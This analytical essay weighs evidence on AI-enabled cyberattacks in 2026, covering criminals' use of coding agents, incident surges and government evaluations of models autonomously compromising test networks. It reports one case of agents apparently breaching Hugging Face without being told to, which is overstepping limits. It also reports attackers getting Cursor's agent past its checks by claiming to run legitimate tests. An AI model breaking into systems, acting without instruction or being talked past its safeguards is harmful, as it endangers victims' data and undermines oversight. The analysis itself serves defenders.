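The best evidence on unskilled attackers comes from the research group OALABS, which recovered a novice's entire working directory. The attacker had used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to break into 14 organizations and steal data, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. The agents did the reconnaissance, wrote the code for the break-ins and collected the data. The attacker carelessly left logs that revealed their identity and their location in Addis Ababa.

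This seriously weakens the claim that beginners get nothing useful from AI. Hutchins's test was about writing malware, and his conclusion may have been right for someone who asks a chatbot for a program and can't fix it. But an agent can run the program, read the error message and try again, so the novice didn't need the knowledge that Hutchins thought was essential. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* had also found that models let low- and mid-skill criminals put together working tools, though it called AI an accelerator, not a revolution.

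More experienced criminals have found agents useful too. In August 2026 the security company Gambit Security reported that Russian-speaking attackers had used the AI programming tool Cursor against seven companies, repeatedly telling its agent that they were running legitimate security tests. Reuters reviewed the data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026). Cursor reportedly sped up parts of the work, but people seem to have kept more control than in the Taiwan case.

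### October to December 2026

On 3 September Hutchins promised to be "the first to raise the alarm" if major AI attacks began. At the time he was mostly seeing "AI slop", with an occasional half-hearted attempt at something better. The following month was so busy that security companies now call it "Black October".

Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms for a report that Claims Journal carried as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most reported large increases in breaches, many of them between 30% and 100%. The Israeli company Sygnia said attacks had tripled from a year earlier, and on 29 October alone it turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. One ransomware gang told a victim trying to pay that it was "too busy" and would return when it had capacity.

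That anecdote suggests the gang had more victims than it could handle, but neither Sygnia nor Reuters gave any evidence that AI was involved. The survey also lacked such evidence. It measured only incidents, and the firms offered AI as the explanation. Some of the increase may come from worried customers, since Wiz, a cloud-security company, counted requests to investigate *suspected* breaches. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, described defenders struggling with false alarms as well as attacks. Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in incidents. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but its count of severe incidents stayed level, and its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders. Still, the increase at so many firms is hard to dismiss, and cheap AI agents are a plausible cause.

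Governments have also begun blaming AI. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that its "speed and nature" indicated the use of AI tools. He then said the government was "confirming" that the attack was AI-enabled, while his office kept to the more cautious wording. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that Burnham didn't explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government may have better evidence that it hasn't published, but speed alone is not enough to show that AI was used. The Canadian government said that AI attacks had hit its systems too, according to Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*.

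In November, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own agents had breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence of what agents can do, but not of what criminals are doing with them. If nobody told the agents to break in, as the word "rogue" suggests, the breach also counts against Hutchins's April claim that a human operator will always need to be in the loop.

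*'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites. Of the October cases, this one most directly challenges Hutchins, because of its cost. The headline's "just $50" is the cost of the AI per attack, so 100 attacks would have cost about $5,000.

In September Marcus Hutchins, known as MalwareTech, had used a much higher price to argue that criminals had little reason to switch to AI. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, on a simulated corporate network with no active defenders. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Hutchins calculated that each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human operators. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the test involved 32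 steps and a breached website is often only the start of an attack. But it would be hard to hire even one competent intruder for $50 a target.

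## Does blaming AI distort the threat picture?

Over-attribution means giving AI a larger role in an attack, or in attacks generally, than the evidence shows. Hutchins thinks it does practical harm, and his *Machine Speed* essay makes the fullest case for this view. He argues that attacks in which AI matters are rare, that AI isn't why attacks are getting faster, and that the models aren't good enough to change that. His fourth premise is that journalists and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, so companies buy AI products when they should be fixing basic weaknesses. This premise would matter most to a defender deciding what to buy, and it has the least evidence behind it.

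### How rare are AI attacks?

The best evidence that AI-linked malware is rare in real attacks is the August 2026 study in which Unit 42 found only 12 of 405 AI-linked samples on customers' machines. Even that count is probably too high. Unit 42 lists eight FunkSec files among the 12, though it mentions seven variants in the text, and the other four samples have looser links to AI. Unit 42 included one because it had arrived alongside AI-branded lures. The most widespread, which reached more than 50 organizations, posed as a recipe finder called Recipe Lister. Unit 42 classes it as a "trojanized AI application" but doesn't explain how it involved AI.

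Proofs of concept were the largest group among the other 97%. Many were designed to attack only the tester's own machine or a private network, and some carried a ransom address from which nobody could recover the money. Security teams had uploaded other files to check that their defenses recognized them, often submitting the same one several times during office hours. The rest were ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

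Some of Unit 42's signs of research code would also fit a careless criminal. It treats detailed debugging messages as something no working attacker would leave on, but JADEPUFFER's agent filled its commands with explanatory notes and used a bitcoin address from technical documentation during a real attack. Unit 42's main evidence that nobody had used the samples against its customers was that the samples didn't appear in its telemetry. That evidence is more reliable, but it also has problems.

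The records stop in June 2025, so they could not include samples that first appeared later, such as PromptLock, even if attackers were using them. The collection also contains only malware already linked to AI, so it would miss a program whose author removed the chatbot's comments before using it. An attacker who asks a model for advice and types the commands by hand leaves no sample to collect.

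Unit 42's parent company sells the products that detected the malware, and Unit 42 could check only malware it already knew about. Both are reasons for caution about its finding that the products blocked every sample. Its finding that such malware is rare is easier to trust, because a security vendor could have sold more by reporting that it was widespread.

AI companies' own records show much more activity. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarizes the study of 832 banned accounts. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% from the first half of the year studied to the second, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. This is some evidence against Hutchins's statement that he doesn't see AI being widely adopted for the manual stages of an intrusion, although the criminals he tracks may not be the ones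 Anthropic banned.

Anthropic found that the least skilled attackers it studied used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. It takes the small gap as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That is plausible, but a count of techniques doesn't show how well the attackers used them.

These accounts show that hundreds of attackers were using one company's models, but they can't show what share of attackers use AI. Hutchins's claim that most threat actors are *not* adopting generative AI isn't based on a count either. He sensibly points out that criminals can already rent malware, phishing and access to company networks from specialists more cheaply than they could do the work themselves with AI. But the specialists may be using AI, and their customers would have no reason to know or care.

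AI-run attacks were probably rare in mid-2025, when Unit 42's records end. Nobody has a good figure for late 2026, and that autumn's incidents make it unsafe to assume the earlier figure still holds.

### Breakout times

The security company CrowdStrike put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, uses CrowdStrike's own chart to argue against its emphasis on AI. The times were already falling before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so chatbots can't have started the decline.

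He is right that the decline began before ChatGPT, but the evidence for that earlier trend is a single drop between two annual averages, from 2021 to 2022. CrowdStrike's averages were 98 minutes for 2021, 84 for 2022, 62 for 2023, 48 for 2024 and 29 for 2025.

Hutchins also describes the fall as steady, but that depends on the measure. The yearly drops were fairly steady in minutes (14, 22, 14 and 19) but less so as percentages (14%, 26%, 23% and 40%). Percentages are probably the better measure, since a 29-minute average can't keep falling by 19 minutes a year. The larger percentage drop in 2025 may mean that something new sped attackers up, such as AI or more attackers logging in with stolen passwords, or it may just reflect a different mix of gangs among the intrusions CrowdStrike saw.

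CrowdStrike's evidence for AI, as Hutchins reports it, includes an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled attackers. This is hard to interpret without a starting number, since it could mean a rise from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900. The figure also has the same weakness as MIT Sloan's 80%, because it counts attacks by people who use AI and doesn't show that AI helped them move from one machine to the next.

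Establishing the cause would require a comparison with similar intrusions by people, and Hutchins found none. Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, a discussion of the company's 2026 incident-response report, credits AI efficiencies with cutting attacks from days to hours but also offers no comparison with attacks that didn't use AI.

Hutchins also argues that language models are slow. He writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". That's true, but WannaCry is the wrong comparison. By his own account, people still do most of the work between initial access and control of the network, so a model would only have to be faster than a person to speed up an attack.

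### The Mythos Preview test

Hutchins relies on the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* for evidence of current models' limits. The test used a simulated network called The Last Ones, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. The model starts with access to the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and got far in most of the others, averaging 22 steps across all ten.

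Hutchins's cost estimate comes from the model's list price. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which would cost $2,500 if all were input and $12,500 if all were output. Ten attempts would cost $25,000 to $125,000. Dividing by the three successes gives about $8,300 to $41,700 per success, which Hutchins rounds to $8,000 to $42,000.

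Hutchins's arithmetic is correct, but his answer is probably several times too high. An agent rereads its own history before each step, so most of its tokens are input, and AI companies usually give a large discount on text the model has recently processed. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. Opus 4.6 had list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so Hutchins's method would have given $500 to $2,500. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token. If it used tokens in similar proportions, a run cost about $425 and a success about $1,400. That is too little to "easily hire multiple human operators", in Hutchins's phrase.

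He also gives the 70% failure rate too much weight. A criminal who could take over three company networks in every ten tries would be very successful. On a monitored network, though, each failed attempt might alert the defenders, and the test couldn't measure that.

The failure rate was already out of date when he published in September. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on the same network six times in ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times in ten. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation last updated in August, reported that the most capable models succeeded six and seven times in ten.

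The same evaluation tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. It succeeded in only one of ten attempts, but its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Once attackers have their own copy of a model, no company can revoke their access.

In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, about a fiftieth of Hutchins's lowest estimate for an easier network.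 The best run cost about $50.

The institute also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen before on its test networks. Hutchins's essay describes AI as merely automating "existing and well-documented attack techniques". That was a fair description of most of the reported attacks, but it may soon be out of date.

Zero Energy still doesn't show what would happen at a well-defended company.

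Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network was smaller than most corporate networks and had automated controls but no security team. A setup mistake gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, in effect a foothold. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clear limits in the older Astra model, which solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated Elite.

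The December results support Hutchins on speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median success took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took more than five. These times aren't directly comparable to CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, because breakout time measures a single move and taking over a whole network is a much bigger job. Still, a security team would have had most of a working day or longer to notice the intruder. The results show that an agent can do skilled work cheaply, but not that it can do so at "machine speed".

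### Headlines, sales and budgets

Hutchins has a good explanation for why AI attacks seem more common than they are. Any attack involving AI makes the news, while an ordinary phishing attack doesn't. He adds that vendors compete to publish on anything "remotely AI-shaped", and that researchers have told him they disagree with the conclusions their marketing departments attached to their work. He doesn't name them, so nobody can check this, but it fits what happened to the 80% figure between the table and the headline.

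Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, similarly says in an article discussing the incident-response report that market demand for "AI impact" drives a hype cycle and makes these campaigns look more prominent than they are. His colleague Richard Emerson says in the same article that organizations must "combat AI with AI". Both men work for a large vendor that sells AI defenses, so commercial interest alone doesn't determine what a researcher concludes.

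A commercial interest in a claim does not make it false. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American government contractor with a cybersecurity business, published *The Offensive Frontier* in 2026. The paper calls for faster "machine-speed" defense, the kind of language Hutchins objects to. It also states that a leading model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. After Zero Energy, that claim is much harder to dismiss as salesmanship.

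AI developers attract the same suspicion. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objects that Amodei didn't explain how the takeover would work or how the agents would escape law enforcement. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne says such arguments come when businesses should be concentrating on hardening their systems.

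The case that exaggerating AI's role misdirects security spending rests on testimony. Hutchins describes companies that buy monitoring to satisfy a cyber insurer and leave the underlying network weak, and he expects AI products to encourage this. He has probably seen it happen, but he gives no budget figures, and neither do Piazza or Guerrero-Saade. A survey could test the claim by asking companies what they postponed to pay for AI products. Frightening headlines could also help security staff get money for basic work that executives had refused to fund for years.

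Hutchins has a stake in this market through Expel, but his advice to rely less on monitoring would hardly help its sales.

His argument that the AI products would not work as advertised is stronger, because it doesn't depend on who is spending what. Many companies send alerts to a security operations center, a team that decides which ones are real, and vendors now offer AI agents to do that sorting. But somebody must then disconnect the infected machine and lock the stolen accounts, which in many companies requires approval from other departments. If that takes 30 minutes, an attacker with a 29-minute breakout time reaches other machines even if the sorting is instantaneous. This objection wouldn't apply to an AI product that could also disconnect machines and lock accounts, but its mistakes would be more disruptive.

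### Dismissing AI too early

The opposite mistake is to treat a real change as hype because earlier claims were hype. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes skeptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. It is only weakly reassuring that no catastrophe happens soon after a release, since criminals need time to get access to a model and learn to use it.

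Evidence from victims also arrives late. Unit 42 published its study 14 months after its records ended. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, task length would have grown about eightfold in those 14 months, and the models released in the spring improved faster than that. The institute warns that such estimates are uncertain and cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. Still, a company that waits for telemetry to confirm the threat will be planning for older models than the ones attackers are using.

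The institute also found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, models with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra could be available without safeguards by the summer of 2027.

Hutchins advises defenders to "do the basics, and do them well", and argues that this holds even if AI is behind the faster attacks. He is largely right. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps password hashes in a protected area, out of reach of an attacker who copies the machine's memory. Another, LAPS, gives each machine a different local administrator password, so one stolen hash won't open them all. Both work without detecting the attacker or reacting quickly, whether a person or a model is looking for the hash. Hutchins also wants security software to disconnect a machine automatically when it detects credential theft, which most such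 software can already do without generative AI.

Incident-response data support the same priorities. Unit 42's 2026 report draws on hundreds of investigations, and the company's discussion of it lists stolen credentials, phishing and known software flaws among the methods attackers still rely on, without giving percentages. The list is a good reason to fix those weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that attackers didn't use AI, because AI agents can also log in with stolen passwords. The agents that attacked Taiwan's government similarly logged in with passwords based on employee numbers.

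But Hutchins overstates what defenses can do when he writes that proper ones can cut off "pretty much every path". Although Zero Energy's designers followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design, the Astra models still found a way through in every completed run. He could fairly reply that a real company should also have people watching for intruders. Nobody has yet published a comparable test with an active security team.

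He also expects most attackers to give up on a well-defended network and move on to an easier one. That makes sense when people do the work, because their time is expensive. An attacker who can leave an AI agent running overnight for $168 has less reason to give up, and more reason to attack small companies that weren't worth a skilled person's time.

One of Hutchins's arguments against AI defense suggests that he should worry more about AI offense. He points out that an attacking agent has the easier job, because each step plainly works or fails, while a defending agent must sort through false alarms and avoid shutting down the business. If so, attackers will probably get reliable agents before defenders do. That is a good reason for a company not to depend on an AI product for protection, but it is also a reason to finish basic security work much sooner than it would if it believed AI attacks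 were mostly marketing.
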